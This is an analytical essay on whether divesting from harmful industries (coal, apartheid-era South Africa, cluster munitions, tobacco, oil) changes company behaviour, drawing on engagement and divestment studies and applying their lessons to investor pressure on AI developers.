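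Thungela has not obviously run the South African mines harder than Anglo did. They produced 16.5 million tonnes for export in 2020, Anglo's last full year. In 2025 they produced 16% less, or 13.85 million tonnes according to Miningmx's *Thungela slides into full year loss after R8.8bn asset impairment*. But this was hardly restraint, because for much of that time South Africa's state railway could not carry as much coal to the port as the mines could supply. The railway has since improved, and Peyper (2026) reported in *Thungela ready to tap extra rail capacity with third-party coal* that the mines were already working close to their export capacity and that Thungela could use any spare trains to move other companies' coal.

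Thungela also expanded abroad by buying into Ensham, an Australian mine that produced 4.0 million tonnes in 2025, according to Thungela's *Annual Financial Statements for the year ended 31 December 2025* (2026). Including Ensham, the group reported 17.8 million tonnes, 8% more than the South African mines had produced in 2020. Buying a working mine increases world coal output only if the previous owner would have closed it or run it less. Projects to extend the lives of the South African mines better show what a new owner can change, and Thungela has completed two. Anglo had already listed such extensions among Thungela's attractions, so Thungela inherited the options with the mines. It is unclear whether Anglo would have paid for the extensions while it was trying to get out of thermal coal.

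Glencore reached its decision after buying 77% of Elk Valley Resources, a Canadian producer of coal for steelmaking. It consulted shareholders with about two thirds of the votes. In *Retention of the coal and carbon steel materials business*, Glencore (2024) reported that over 95% of those who expressed a preference wanted it to keep the coal business. Some declined to choose, and Glencore did not say how many. The main reason for keeping the business was that its profits could pay for new copper mines and larger payouts to shareholders. Many shareholders also doubted that a separation would help the environment, because Glencore had promised to run down its thermal coal mines over time. The board kept the option of separating the business later.

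Glencore produced about 106 million tonnes of thermal coal in 2023 and just under 100 million in 2024, according to its production reports. The decision came in August 2024, so it can't explain much of that fall. When Glencore cut output at its Cerrejón mine in Colombia in 2025, it blamed low prices.

Both companies described their actions as responsible, and railways and coal prices explain the recent output of both better than ownership does. Ownership may matter more later. Glencore has promised to let its thermal coal mines decline, while Thungela has been extending the lives of some of its mines and has few other businesses. But Glencore's shareholders wanted the coal for the cash it brings in, and they may want more coal if prices rise.

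### General Motors leaves South Africa

In the 1980s many foreign companies responded to the campaign against apartheid by selling their South African subsidiaries. Such withdrawals were one of the campaign's main aims, and the sale of General Motors' business shows what they could mean in practice.

In October 1986 General Motors announced that it would sell its South African carmaker to a group led by the local managers. Roger Smith, the chairman, said the company was disappointed by how slowly apartheid was ending and that the business had been losing money. The new owners renamed it Delta Motor Corporation and kept building Opel and Isuzu vehicles under licence in Port Elizabeth. Workers went on strike over the terms of the sale, demanding severance pay and seats on the new board, and the managers dismissed several hundred of them.

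General Motors had stopped selling vehicles to the South African police and army earlier that year. It left the country at least partly for ethical reasons, and the new management of its factory said almost at once that it would be willing to resume those sales. This is a clear case of control passing to a less cautious owner.

The departure was also only partial. General Motors kept doing business with Delta through the licences, much as many sellers of polluting plants kept trading with the buyers. The company bought 49% of Delta in 1997, after apartheid had ended, and the rest in 2004.

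William Kaempfer, James Lehman and Anton Lowenberg analysed this kind of withdrawal in *Divestment, Investment Sanctions, and Disinvestment* (1987). They treated the severity of apartheid as the result of a political contest between interest groups, and concluded that outside economic pressure could weaken or strengthen the system, depending on which groups gained and lost. Selling subsidiaries might strengthen apartheid, because a foreign company in a hurry to leave has to accept a low price, and white South African businesses were best placed to buy.

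Suppose a South African factory is worth $100 million to whoever runs it, and its American owner sells it to local buyers for $60 million to get out. The buyers are $40 million better off, and the factory makes as many cars as before. If the buyers support apartheid, the campaign has made supporters of apartheid richer, but if they think apartheid is bad for business, it has given more money and influence to people who want reform. The sale also hurts the country, because the $60 million may leave South Africa and the old owner will not be there to pay for the next factory or supply the next design. A ban on new investment would hurt the country in this way too, but it would not give anyone a cheap factory.

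This supports Teoh and her colleagues' suspicion that the boycott had moved operations to more indifferent owners. It doesn't settle whether the withdrawals sped up the end of apartheid, since General Motors leaving could alarm the government and white voters even if its factory kept making as many cars as before.

### A separate company for cluster bombs

Hanwha, a South Korean conglomerate, makes solar panels as well as weapons. Many funds refused to invest in it because it made cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Some of these bombs fail to explode on landing, then kill civilians years later. In 2020 Hanwha moved that business into a separate company, Korea Defense Industry, and then gave up its stake. South Korea has not joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, so the new company could legally keep making them.

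Other arms makers stopped making cluster munitions altogether under pressure from investors. Hanwha removed the objection to its own shares while the weapons stayed in production, which also made the next campaign harder. When cluster munitions were a small part of a conglomerate, investors could press it to drop them by threatening the value of all its other businesses, including solar panels. A company that depends on munitions has much less reason to give them up, and it was probably never going to attract those investors.

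### Which AI deals would be like this?

Someone who sells a few shares in a listed AI company has no say in who buys them, but a company that sells a whole business chooses the buyer and can refuse to sell or put conditions in the contract. General Motors could have made a ban on sales to the police a condition of its licences, and Apache could have set money aside for plugging the wells it sold. Such conditions have been rare in the oil industry. In 2023 the Environmental Defense Fund and Ceres, another environmental group, published what they called the first climate guidance for these deals (Environmental Defense Fund, *First climate guidance developed for oil and gas merger and acquisition transactions*, 2023).

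The closest match in AI would be the sale of an entire laboratory. The buyer could replace the board, cut the safety team, and decide which models to release and to whom, as Delta's managers could decide which customers to serve. But an AI laboratory depends more on its staff than a coal mine does, and researchers who distrust the new owner can leave. That gives them some bargaining power before a sale, but after it the most cautious people could be the first to leave.

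A data centre is more like a power station. Global Energy Monitor (2025) reports that private equity firms accounted for 80–90% of data centre mergers and acquisitions over three years. The owner of a data centre often rents it out and may not know what the tenant is training. A new owner could still weaken the building's security or accept tenants that the old one would have rejected. If Bellon's results carry over to data centres, how such an owner behaves will depend a lot on whether it is legally liable when something goes wrong.

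An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Selling a copy of the weights is unlike selling a mine or factory, because the seller still has the original. The sale therefore adds an owner instead of replacing one, and each additional owner can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The seller can write limits into the contract, but it may never find out that the buyer has broken them, and it cannot be sure of getting every copy back.

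Small companies could take on old oil wells cheaply because they would never have to pay the full cost of neglecting them. Similarly, a buyer with few assets would not have to pay the full cost if a model whose weights it bought caused serious damage, and neither would a rich buyer if the disaster were large enough.

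## What shareholders achieve by staying

Mark van Baal of Follow This told Gas Outlook that responsible investors should keep their oil shares and use the power that comes with them. Jules van Binsbergen made a similar case to Knowledge at Wharton. If 49% of a company's shareholders back a green proposal, he said, concerned investors need only a little over 1% more to pass it.

Both arguments assume the investors who stay will press the company, but many don't. In *Coordinated Engagements*, Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2026) looked at 1,733 institutions that had signed the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a network founded with United Nations support. Only 224 (13%) had joined any of the 31 joint campaigns the network ran from 2007 onwards. Some of the others press companies on their own, but Dimson and his colleagues think most are small investors that don't engage at all.

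### Private requests to American companies

Between 1999 and 2009, one large asset manager privately asked 613 American companies to make changes, according to *Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015), which summarises a study by Karakaş, Elroy Dimson and Xi Li. The manager pursued 2,152 issues through letters, calls and meetings, and companies made the requested change in 18% of cases. Success usually took two or three approaches and about a year. Requests about corporate governance, such as executive pay, succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 13% for environmental and social requests.

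An earlier draft of *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2012) breaks the success rate down further by topic. Requests about environmental management succeeded in 17.6% of cases and those about labour standards in 16.9%. The rate was below 10% for human rights, public health, and sustainability management and reporting. The low figure for reporting is surprising, since writing a report usually costs a company less than changing how it treats its workers. These rates are slightly too low, because some requests were still in progress when the data ended in 2009.

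It is harder to say how many of the changes the asset manager caused. For example, it asked a well-known technology company three times to deal with an environmental problem, and recorded a success when the company adopted a plan to take back and recycle its products. But Greenpeace had publicly demanded greener behaviour before the manager first asked. Nearly half of all the manager's requests came within a week of public news about the company concerned.

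The manager owned only 0.1% of the average company it approached, and the size of its holding made no clear difference to whether it succeeded. The companies were presumably responding more to the argument or the risk of bad publicity than to the votes. An investor who sells might therefore lose less influence than one would expect from the loss of its votes, provided the company will still talk to it. Greenpeace got the technology company's attention without being a large shareholder.

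After a successful request, the company's shares beat those of companies of similar size by 7.1% over the following year. After a failed request, they did no better or worse than those companies' shares. Dimson and his colleagues take this as evidence that responsible ownership creates value. It also suggests that companies mostly agreed to changes that cost their shareholders nothing, so the 18% success rate is weak evidence of how they would respond to a request that lowered profits.

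### Asking together

Joint requests succeed much more often. Dimson and colleagues report that in the 2015 study, environmental and social requests succeeded 45.2% of the time when the manager worked with others and 2.8% of the time when it worked alone. The overall success rate was 13%, which implies that only about a quarter of the requests were joint. Investors may have worked together mainly on issues they expected to win.

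The later study avoids part of this problem, because the network's staff decided how each campaign would work. In some campaigns all investors had equal duties, while in others one or more lead investors did most of the work with support from the rest. The average campaign involved 26 investors and lasted about two years, and 52.7% of the 1,077 requests with a recorded result succeeded. Having a leader raised the success rate by 23–31%, after allowing for differences between the companies and between the groups of investors. Leaders did better still when they came from the same country as the company.

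An investor with a small stake who leads a campaign pays the whole cost and gets a tiny part of the benefit, so investors need another reason to lead one. Dimson and his colleagues found such a reason: fund managers who had led campaigns attracted more money from clients in the following years.

The 52.7% success rate is an imperfect measure of shareholders' influence. In many campaigns, success meant that the company scored higher on a checklist of policies, practices and disclosures at the end than at the start, and scores can rise for reasons other than the campaign. One campaign, on corporate lobbying over climate policy, succeeded at every company, which Dimson and his colleagues attribute to worldwide support for limiting global warming. Another asked companies to disclose their effect on forests and failed at every company because they didn't have the data. The leader effect is more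 reliable than the average success rate, though nearly all the campaigns with leaders came later, when companies may have been readier to agree. Dimson and his colleagues doubt that investors' growing experience explains the difference.

More than three quarters of these requests went to companies outside the United States and Britain. Joint pressure is riskier in the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, because investors who agree to act together to influence a company may legally count as a group and have to disclose what they are doing.

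### When the voters are forced to sell

None of this shows what a company loses when an active shareholder leaves. *Exit or Voice?* (Saint-Jean, 2025), a study of 1,995 American mutual funds and 1,910 companies, comes closest to measuring this loss.

Saint-Jean classed funds as "voice" funds if they had voted for more than 85% of the social proposals that shareholders put forward and management opposed. "Exit" funds were those that held more of the companies with good social ratings, other things being equal. Funds choose what to own, so a fund that sells just before a scandal may have seen it coming. Saint-Jean therefore looked at times when clients withdrew so much money that a fund had to sell shares across its whole portfolio, regardless of how any one company had behaved.

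When voice funds had to sell 1% of a company's shares, the chance that the company would face a social controversy in the next year rose by almost 30%. Controversies here are news reports of recent misconduct, such as discrimination, fraud or mistreatment of workers. The average company faces a controversy in 2.5% of quarters, so a 30% increase would raise its yearly chance from roughly 10% to 13%. Forced sales by exit funds made no difference on average.

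Events at the French bank Natixis make the result more convincing. In 2018 the bank lost over $300 million on bets on the South Korean stock market, and cut its American share funds' holdings by almost half. Controversies then increased at companies where Natixis's voice funds had been important shareholders and all directors faced election every year. Companies whose directors serve overlapping three-year terms respond less to voice funds, probably because fewer directors have to worry about the next vote.

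This is the best evidence that selling shares can make a company behave worse. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size, because 1% of the votes rarely decides anything. The evidence covers only sellers who had nearly always voted against management on social issues, so it is compatible with Heath and colleagues' finding that socially responsible funds in general don't change companies.

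### Index managers and emissions

The big index fund managers can't sell a company they dislike while it stays in the index, so they can influence it only by voting their shares and talking with the company. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Azar, Duro and colleagues, 2020) examines BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street's holdings in about 8,000 companies. The three managers were more likely to hold talks with companies that emitted a lot of carbon, and companies' emissions tended to fall after the managers' stakes grew. This pattern became stronger as the managers made public promises about climate change.

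Azar and colleagues rightly call this an "association" in their abstract, because, as Saint-Jean points out, company ownership is not random. Index managers own larger stakes in companies that join popular indexes, and these companies may also face more attention from the press, regulators and customers. The general pressure to cut emissions after 2015 may also explain part of the change, as with the companies that Norway excluded.

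To get closer to cause and effect, Azar and his colleagues used two stock indexes, the Russell 1000 for large American companies and the Russell 2000 for smaller ones. A company that drops from the bottom of the Russell 1000 to the top of the Russell 2000 becomes a far bigger part of its index, so index funds buy more of its shares. But it dropped because its market value fell compared with other companies', and a struggling company may emit less simply because it produces less.

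Whyte, by contrast, blamed the growth of the same three managers for more drilling at BP and Shell, on weaker evidence.

### Three directors at ExxonMobil

The best-known victory for shareholders who stayed came in 2021, when Engine No. 1, a new investment firm, tried to replace four of ExxonMobil's twelve directors. The firm owned 0.02% of the company, according to Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021). About 40% of Exxon's shares belonged to individuals, who usually side with management.

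Engine No. 1 needed other shareholders' votes, and many of them were already unhappy with Exxon. BlackRock and Vanguard had backed the 2017 proposal on climate reporting, and in 2020 BlackRock and the Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS voted against some of management's candidates for the board, according to NYU Stern's *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021). CalSTRS and three other large public pension funds announced before the 2021 vote that they would back Engine No. 1's candidates. BlackRock, with 6.7% of the shares, supported three of the four, as Morningstar's *Exxon Battle Was About More Than Board Seats* reported, and Vanguard and State Street, which together held 13.9%, each supported at least two.

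Two of the candidates, Gregory Goff and Kaisa Hietala, won seats on the day of the vote, while a third, Alexander Karsner, was in a race too close to call, according to ExxonMobil (2021). In June, ExxonMobil (2021) announced that Karsner had also won a seat and that three of the old directors had left. The race was so close that Karsner could have lost if a few pension funds had already sold their oil shares. Shareholders also passed two proposals asking for reports on Exxon's lobbying.

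BlackRock's reasons were mostly about money. *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) reports that BlackRock thought Exxon's plans wouldn't keep the company prosperous in a low-carbon economy and that the board knew too little about energy. Goff had experience in American energy production, Hietala in renewable products, and Karsner in energy infrastructure and technology. An investor who wanted only higher profits could have voted for all three.

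Exxon has invested heavily in oil since then. In October 2023, with the three new directors still on the board, it agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a large Texas shale producer, for about $60 billion in its own shares. Exxon's output of oil and gas rose from about 3.7 million barrels a day in 2021 to 4.3 million in 2024, largely because of that purchase. In January 2022 it did promise to reach net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, but the promise excludes emissions from the fuel its customers burn, which make up most of the total.

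Nothing in Exxon's record suggests that three new directors turned the company away from oil. They made up a quarter of the board, and most of the shareholders who elected them had never asked Exxon to shrink. Still, Exxon might have invested even more with the old board, and Pioneer's wells were already producing before Exxon bought them.

### The coalition since 2021

A campaign like Engine No. 1's would find fewer allies today. By its own count, BlackRock supported 47% of environmental and social shareholder proposals in the year to June 2021 and about 4% in the year to June 2024. It says many of the newer proposals are too prescriptive or ask for things companies already do. In February 2024 the fund management arms of JPMorgan and State Street left Climate Action 100+, a coalition that presses the biggest emitters to change, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business.

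The law has also become less favorable to shareholders who press for change. In February 2025 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned that large shareholders who press management too hard, for example by making their votes depend on a particular change, may have to file much more detailed disclosures. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they worked out what the warning meant.

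Exxon sued Follow This and another investor, Arjuna Capital, in January 2024 to keep their climate proposal off the ballot. The investors withdrew it, and a judge dismissed the case after Arjuna promised not to file a similar proposal. In 2025 the SEC's staff allowed Exxon to offer individual shareholders a standing instruction to vote with the board, which could secure many votes for the board because individuals own so much of Exxon. Follow This paused its proposals at the big oil companies that April because too few investors would support them.

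Investors who keep a BlackRock index fund now add few votes to proposals like these. However, BlackRock decided to give certain institutional clients more say over votes from 2022, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so a cautious pension fund could keep its index fund and still vote for such proposals.

### Selling as a threat

An investor can also stay while making clear that it might sell. In Admati and Pfleiderer's model, a large shareholder knows something about the manager's conduct that the market doesn't. Suppose a chief executive can gain $1 million from an action that will eventually lower the share price from $100 to $90, and plans to sell 200,000 shares before anyone finds out. If the large shareholder notices and sells first, other investors guess the reason and the price falls at once. The chief executive then loses $2 million on the shares, more than the $1 million gain, and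 is better off not taking the action. The threat is believable because the large shareholder wants to sell before the bad news spreads.

The sale moves the price because other investors infer something about future profits from it. They may learn nothing about profits from a sale made on moral grounds. If an AI developer skips a safety test and the danger falls entirely on the public, profit-minded investors have no reason to pay less for its shares when a worried shareholder sells. The model fits much better if skipping the test could lead to a ruinous lawsuit or a ban, because those would hurt profits. Saint-Jean adds that the model may work better for stopping managers from doing something bad than for getting them to do something good. That would make it more useful for defending an existing safeguard than for winning a new one.

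A shareholder who threatens to sell also has to be willing to do it. Dasgupta and Piacentino find in *The Wall Street Walk when Blockholders Compete for Flows* that the threat is less credible when the shareholder is a fund manager competing for clients' money. The manager may be reluctant to sell if, for instance, selling looks like admitting that buying was a mistake.

In *Does Money Talk?*, Gantchev, Giannetti and Li (2022) tested whether companies respond to this kind of threat. They collected bad news about companies' environmental and social conduct around the world, mostly about fairly ordinary problems such as a supplier's pollution or poor working conditions. They compared companies by how many of their shares belonged to investors whose past holdings had high ESG ratings. These investors sold more than others after bad news, but the total amount sold was small.

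The companies still changed. After bad environmental news, companies that paid managers partly in shares cut their greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue by 36.5% more if they had one standard deviation more of these investors. Their environmental and social ratings also improved by 7.2% more. Gantchev and his colleagues think managers feared that the first few share sales would lead to many more. Companies that sold more products in countries where people care about these issues lost some sales after bad news, but did not improve more than others.

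Those effects are large, but companies with many such investors and share-based pay may differ from other companies in ways that are hard to measure. Saint-Jean's estimate, based on forced sales, is more cautious. Exit funds influenced only companies whose chief executive's wealth depended heavily on the share price, and even there they had less effect than voice funds. In both studies, the manager's own shareholding matters, so the AI founders with the most to lose from a costly safeguard may also be the most sensitive to a threat to sell.

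An investor must also still own shares to threaten to sell them. Gantchev and his colleagues argue that managers improve because they worry that the concerned investors who remain will sell, and because they want to win back those who left. Edmans and colleagues object to excluding a whole industry because an investor who has sold everything and will never return gives managers neither reason to improve.

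### Leaving in public

Some investors sell only if talking to a company fails. The Church of England talks to fossil fuel companies first, sells publicly if they don't change, and says it may buy back in if they later do. ECGI's *Divestment more than just selling shares*, a blog post by Marco Becht, calls this "voice and conditional exit" and argues that selling quietly is much less effective. The post mentions a report that the fund manager Aviva is giving up its policy of engaging first and selling if that fails.

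Becht and colleagues measured what happened to share prices when fossil fuel divestment pledges spread widely on Twitter. Over three days around the 25 most viral dates, American companies on the campaign's target list lost 0.9% more than market movements would explain, or $87 billion in total. Other heavy emitters, such as cement makers and airlines, lost 0.2%, although the campaign hadn't called for selling them. Companies with strong climate records showed no significant fall.

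When Ireland's parliament voted in January 2017 to make the state investment fund divest, the 40 American companies with the largest fossil fuel reserves lost $31 billion in market value in a week. The fund's sales were far too small to explain the drop. At the end of that year it held shares in only 16 of the 40 companies, and it owned about €1.5 million of shares in Exxon, a company worth $354 billion. Becht and his colleagues think investors took the vote as a sign that stricter climate laws were coming.

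The size of the loss depends a lot on how it is measured. The January 2017 figure is $31 billion over seven days but $11 billion over three. Some of the largest falls came around announcements by the Vatican, a group of twelve cities and the actor Leonardo DiCaprio, and an actor's pledge probably told oil investors little about future laws. The study also measures prices, not what companies did afterwards, so it can't show that oil companies became more careful.

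The Irish fund also kept some of its voice after divesting. It lost its votes in the fossil fuel companies it sold, but Hermes EOS, a firm it was paying to vote its shares and talk to companies on its behalf, continued to press fossil fuel companies after the sale.

### When the product is the harm

Most of the successes so far changed how a company makes something, or what it tells the public. Tobacco is harder because a cigarette maker can't make ordinary cigarettes harmless, and would lose most of its business if it stopped selling them. Shareholders can still ask the company to keep children out of its tobacco fields or its advertising, and it can agree without losing many sales.

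A pension fund with 1% of a hypothetical $100 billion tobacco company would lose $2 million if the company spent $200 million on a programme against child labour. If cigarettes accounted for $80 billion of the company's value, ending cigarette sales would cost the fund $800 million. By Broccardo and colleagues' reasoning, a slightly altruistic owner with a small stake in every company might still vote to end sales, because the deaths are so much worse than the lost profit. But the large cigarette makers all still sell cigarettes. Fund managers vote with other people's money, and few would risk explaining an $800 million loss to pensioners.

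Even a successful vote at one tobacco company might achieve little, since most smokers would switch to another brand. An AI developer that stopped building more capable models would face a similar problem if its researchers, chips and customers moved to its rivals. Asking it to stop would still have some value, because the rivals might take months to catch up, but other shareholders would be much harder to persuade to bear the cost.

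Companies that only serve the tobacco industry have an easier choice. In 1996, after pressure from religious investors, 3M said its billboard business would stop taking cigarette advertisements, which were a small part of its sales. Under similar pressure, the household goods company Kimberly-Clark separated its cigarette-paper business into a new company in 1995. The new company kept making the paper, just as Hanwha's cluster munitions stayed in production after a similar separation.

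### What this means for requests to AI companies

Shareholder requests to AI developers range from publishing a report to giving up the product. The past results in this table are a rough guide because the companies and periods differ.

| Request to an AI developer | What it costs the company | Closest past request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety test results, accidents or lobbying | Some secrecy and embarrassment | Reports on Exxon's lobbying; sustainability reporting | Exxon's shareholders voted for both lobbying reports; under 10% of private requests about sustainability management and reporting succeeded |
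| Appoint directors who understand AI risk | Some of management's control | Governance requests; Exxon's new directors | 24% of private requests succeeded; three seats won at Exxon |
| Tighten security, admit outside evaluators, protect staff who report dangers | Money and time | Environmental management and labour standards | About 17% of private requests succeeded |
| Delay a model until it passes its safety tests | Sales, and perhaps a lead over rivals | No close match | Unknown |
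| Stop building more capable models | Much of its future business | Asking a cigarette maker to stop selling cigarettes | The large makers still sell them |

AI developers should find some disclosure requests easier to meet than the companies in the forest campaign did. Those companies didn't have the data, whereas a developer that tests its models before release already has the results. It may still refuse to disclose them because they would help competitors or because they are alarming.

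A developer could also publish a policy without intending to follow it when doing so becomes expensive. Suppose shareholders ask it to state which test results would make it delay a release, and it agrees. That would count as a success on a scorecard like those in the PRI campaigns. Two years later, a model fails the test while a rival is about to launch something better, and keeping the promise could lose the developer billions of dollars in sales. The evidence from past engagement mostly covers whether companies make such promises, rather than whether they keep them. Still, directors, staff and regulators can hold the company to a published threshold, and a shareholder who has threatened to sell has a clear point at which to do so.

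Suppliers have more room to compromise, much as 3M did. A chip maker could refuse to sell to developers with poor security and still sell to everyone else. But if shareholders asked it to stop supplying frontier AI altogether, and those sales produced most of its profit, it would be in nearly the same position as the cigarette makers.

The 2012 draft by Dimson and colleagues also found that requests were more likely to succeed at companies that had plenty of cash and spent less on research and on new buildings and equipment. Frontier developers spend heavily on both, so even an inexpensive safeguard competes with the next data centre for money and attention. At a company like Alphabet, where the founders control the vote, other shareholders also have to persuade them.

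## What divestment campaigns changed in politics, law and reputation

Many campaigners want to make an industry disreputable so that politicians find it easier to regulate, and do not expect share sales to deprive companies of money. If divestment helps to bring about a law, that law applies whoever owns the shares, so it matters much less whether the buyers are less cautious than the sellers.

*Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013) describes how this could work in six stages, taken from research on how organisations fall out of favour. First, campaigners blame an industry for breaking a social norm, for example by selling a product that kills its users. The industry defends itself, and the campaigners reject the defence. People who had no opinion then weigh the two accounts. If they side with the campaigners, they start to condemn the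 industry too, and eventually one damning label overshadows everything else about it. Finally, people act on the label. Graduates apply elsewhere, customers switch, and legislators vote for a tax. The process stops if the public doesn't hold the companies responsible or accepts their explanation.

Investors who publicly sell their shares help spread the campaign's accusation. Churches and health organisations usually sell first, then universities and cities, and finally large pension funds and investors abroad.

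Investors with no ethical objection may then pay less for the shares because they expect a new law. If they think there is a one-in-five chance that a law will soon halve the company's profits, they expect the share that pays $10 a year and costs $125 to pay $9 a year on average, and will pay only $112.50 for it. The estimates for single companies predict the same 10% fall if 10% of investors sell, but the expectation of a law can cause it with hardly any selling.

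Ansar and colleagues conclude that stigma threatens fossil fuel companies far more than investors' sales of their holdings do. They write that almost all of the nine earlier campaigns they studied, including those over Darfur and adult services, won restrictive laws. Their table of outcomes supports a weaker claim. It lists no political effect for four of the nine, including adult services, and shows that most arms makers escaped disapproval. The high taxes it lists for alcohol are much older than the campaign. The 2007 American law on Sudan mainly permitted states and cities to divest, and Asian state oil companies kept Sudan's oil flowing.

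The nine campaigns also have no comparison group of industries that people disliked but nobody divested from, so it is hard to tell whether divestment leads to laws or whether public anger leads to both.

### South Africa

In the mid-1980s, investors sold shares in companies that operated in South Africa. Within the same few years, banks cut off loans, foreign governments restricted trade, and South Africans went on strike and protested, so it is difficult to say what the investors contributed.

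The banks did the most visible financial damage. Bank of Boston ended new loans in March 1985, and in August Chase Manhattan told its South African customers that it would not renew their existing loans. Most other American banks soon followed. Ansar and colleagues report two very different estimates of American bank lending. Richard Knight put it at $4.7 billion in 1984, about a fifth of South Africa's foreign debt, while Teoh and her colleagues counted $1.3 billion in 1985, or 5.7%. The evidence is clearer that lenders became unwilling to make long-term loans. Debt due within a year rose from 56% of the total in 1982 to 82% in 1986, and the government had to impose exchange controls and negotiate with more than 300 banks.

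Harvard and Columbia sold shares in 1986 and 1987, after Chase had acted, though many researchers treat those sales as the campaign's turning point. Churches had pressed the banks earlier, pledging in 1980 to withdraw $250 million from those with ties to South Africa. But the banks also had a commercial reason to leave, because the townships were in revolt and the government had declared a state of emergency in July 1985. Several other countries had debt crises in the same decade.

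The strongest case for share sales rests on the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986, which banned new American investment in South Africa and sales to its police and army. Congress passed it over President Reagan's veto. *Does Fossil Fuel Divestment Work*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, credits the law to some form of divestment by 26 states, 22 counties and more than 90 cities, although that count appears to include decisions made after the vote. Years of argument in state legislatures and city councils probably made apartheid harder for Congress to ignore, as did television pictures of police beating protesters.

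Researchers could test whether members of Congress from states that had divested before the vote were more likely to vote to override the veto than similar members from states that had not. Ansar and colleagues did not try this, and no study appears to have done so.

The end of apartheid is even harder to attribute, because there is no comparable case to test it against. Unions and township organisations had made South Africa difficult to govern, and after the Cold War ended the government could no longer claim to be a barrier against communism. Lansing and Kuruvilla, whom Ansar and his colleagues cite, wrote in 1988 that sanctions and company withdrawals had if anything strengthened white economic power, and that change would have to come from within. Two years later the government released Nelson Mandela and began to negotiate. Outside pressure may have contributed more than Lansing and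 Kuruvilla thought, but trade sanctions and the loss of bank credit are more likely causes than share sales, which had little visible effect on share prices.

### Tobacco

Most tobacco divestment followed regulation and lawsuits. The 1969 federal law that took cigarette advertisements off American radio and television came after the Surgeon General's report on smoking and cancer. Ansar and colleagues cite the law as an example of what stigma can achieve, but they date the start of the divestment campaign to the 1980s. Harvard sold its tobacco shares, worth nearly $58 million, in 1990. Several public pension funds sold in the mid-1990s, partly because they feared for the industry's profits after the Food and Drug Administration moved towards regulating tobacco in 1994. By then, Mississippi and other states had also begun to sue the companies for the cost of treating smokers.

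The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), the largest public pension fund in the United States, decided to sell its tobacco investments in 2000, two years after tobacco companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion. CalPERS presented the decision as financial, according to R Street Institute's *CalPERS considers*. Its staff expected the industry to get into serious trouble, Chief Investment Officer's *CalPERS Decision to Divest from Tobacco Is Costly* reported.

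The expected trouble never came, and tobacco shares rose sharply. CalPERS's *Five-Year Divestment Review* (2021) estimated that excluding tobacco had cost the fund $3.69 billion up to June 2020. An earlier estimate, up to June 2018, was $3.58 billion, or about 1% of the fund's assets. Whoever bought the shares earned that money instead, as Davies and Van Wesep would have predicted.

These figures depend a lot on the period. Avoiding tobacco gained the fund $856 million between the board's previous decision to keep the exclusion and June 2020. The total cost may have stayed high despite that gain because the fund's consultant, Wilshire, carries old gains and losses forward at the whole fund's rate of return, a method explained in Gellhaus (2025), *Consultant Review of CalPERS Divestments*. At 7% a year, a $3 billion loss grows by $210 million in a year when tobacco shares do no better than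 the rest of the fund.

Officials at CalPERS and CalSTRS have also said that past divestments cost pensioners $8 or $9 billion. DeSmog's *As California Considers Dropping Fossil Fuels from Major Pension Funds, New Report* describes that figure as disputed and out of date. Most of it seems to come from the older South Africa campaign. Axios' *Anti-tobacco policy has cost California pensioners bigly* gave Wilshire's estimates as $4.94 billion for South Africa and $3.68 billion for tobacco, a total of $8.6 billion.

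Nobody has estimated what the money achieved. Gellhaus says that Wilshire's review leaves out any benefit to society, and according to the fund's own policy, divesting often results in "a mere transfer of ownership". Truth Initiative's *California state pension fund extends tobacco divestment* reports that the investment committee nevertheless voted 9–3 in 2016 to keep the tobacco ban and extend it to outside managers, who held about $550 million of tobacco shares at the time.

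By 2013 only about 80 of roughly 1,000 large funds and organisations had sold most of their tobacco shares. They had sold about $5 billion worth, while the ten largest tobacco companies were worth $500 billion. According to research that Ansar and colleagues cite, Philip Morris became less unpopular after it moved into food, while it was strengthening its position as the world's leading cigarette maker.

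Divestment could still have helped later laws pass. Meir Statman, a finance professor, argued that calls to sell tobacco shares rallied people to political action. No study seems to have checked whether American states moved faster to raise cigarette taxes or ban indoor smoking after their pension funds excluded tobacco. Such a study would have to compare each state's pace before and after the exclusion, because a state opposed to smoking is likely to both exclude tobacco and pass these laws anyway.

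### Cluster munitions

Campaigners have a better case with cluster munitions, because some companies stopped making them even though no law required it. *Financing Our Final Hour* (Kemp, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) says investor campaigns were closely involved in the diplomacy that led to a treaty, but it doesn't test how much difference the investors made.

Norway's oil fund excluded several makers of cluster munitions in 2005, and Belgium banned investment in them in 2007. In May 2008 more than 100 countries adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring the weapons. Norway's government also led the treaty negotiations, so the same political will may have produced both the fund's earlier exclusions and the treaty. After 2008 the Dutch peace organisation PAX published lists of the producers and the banks and funds that financed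 them, and many European investors drew up their own exclusion lists.

Singapore and the United States never joined the treaty. Singapore Technologies Engineering announced in 2015 that it no longer made cluster munitions or anti-personnel mines. A state-owned investment company held about half of the manufacturer's shares, so ethical investors could not have outvoted the government. The manufacturer presumably cared about its reputation abroad.

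Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, announced in August 2016 that it would stop making them. It blamed falling orders and a political climate that made it hard to get foreign sales approved. A few months earlier, the Obama administration had held back deliveries to Saudi Arabia after Saudi forces used Textron's bombs in Yemen. Textron was losing customers, but there is little sign that it was short of shareholders, even though the episode looks like the last stage of stigma, when governments act on public disapproval. Textron also earned most of its money from aircraft and other products, so it could lose little money by giving up the bombs.

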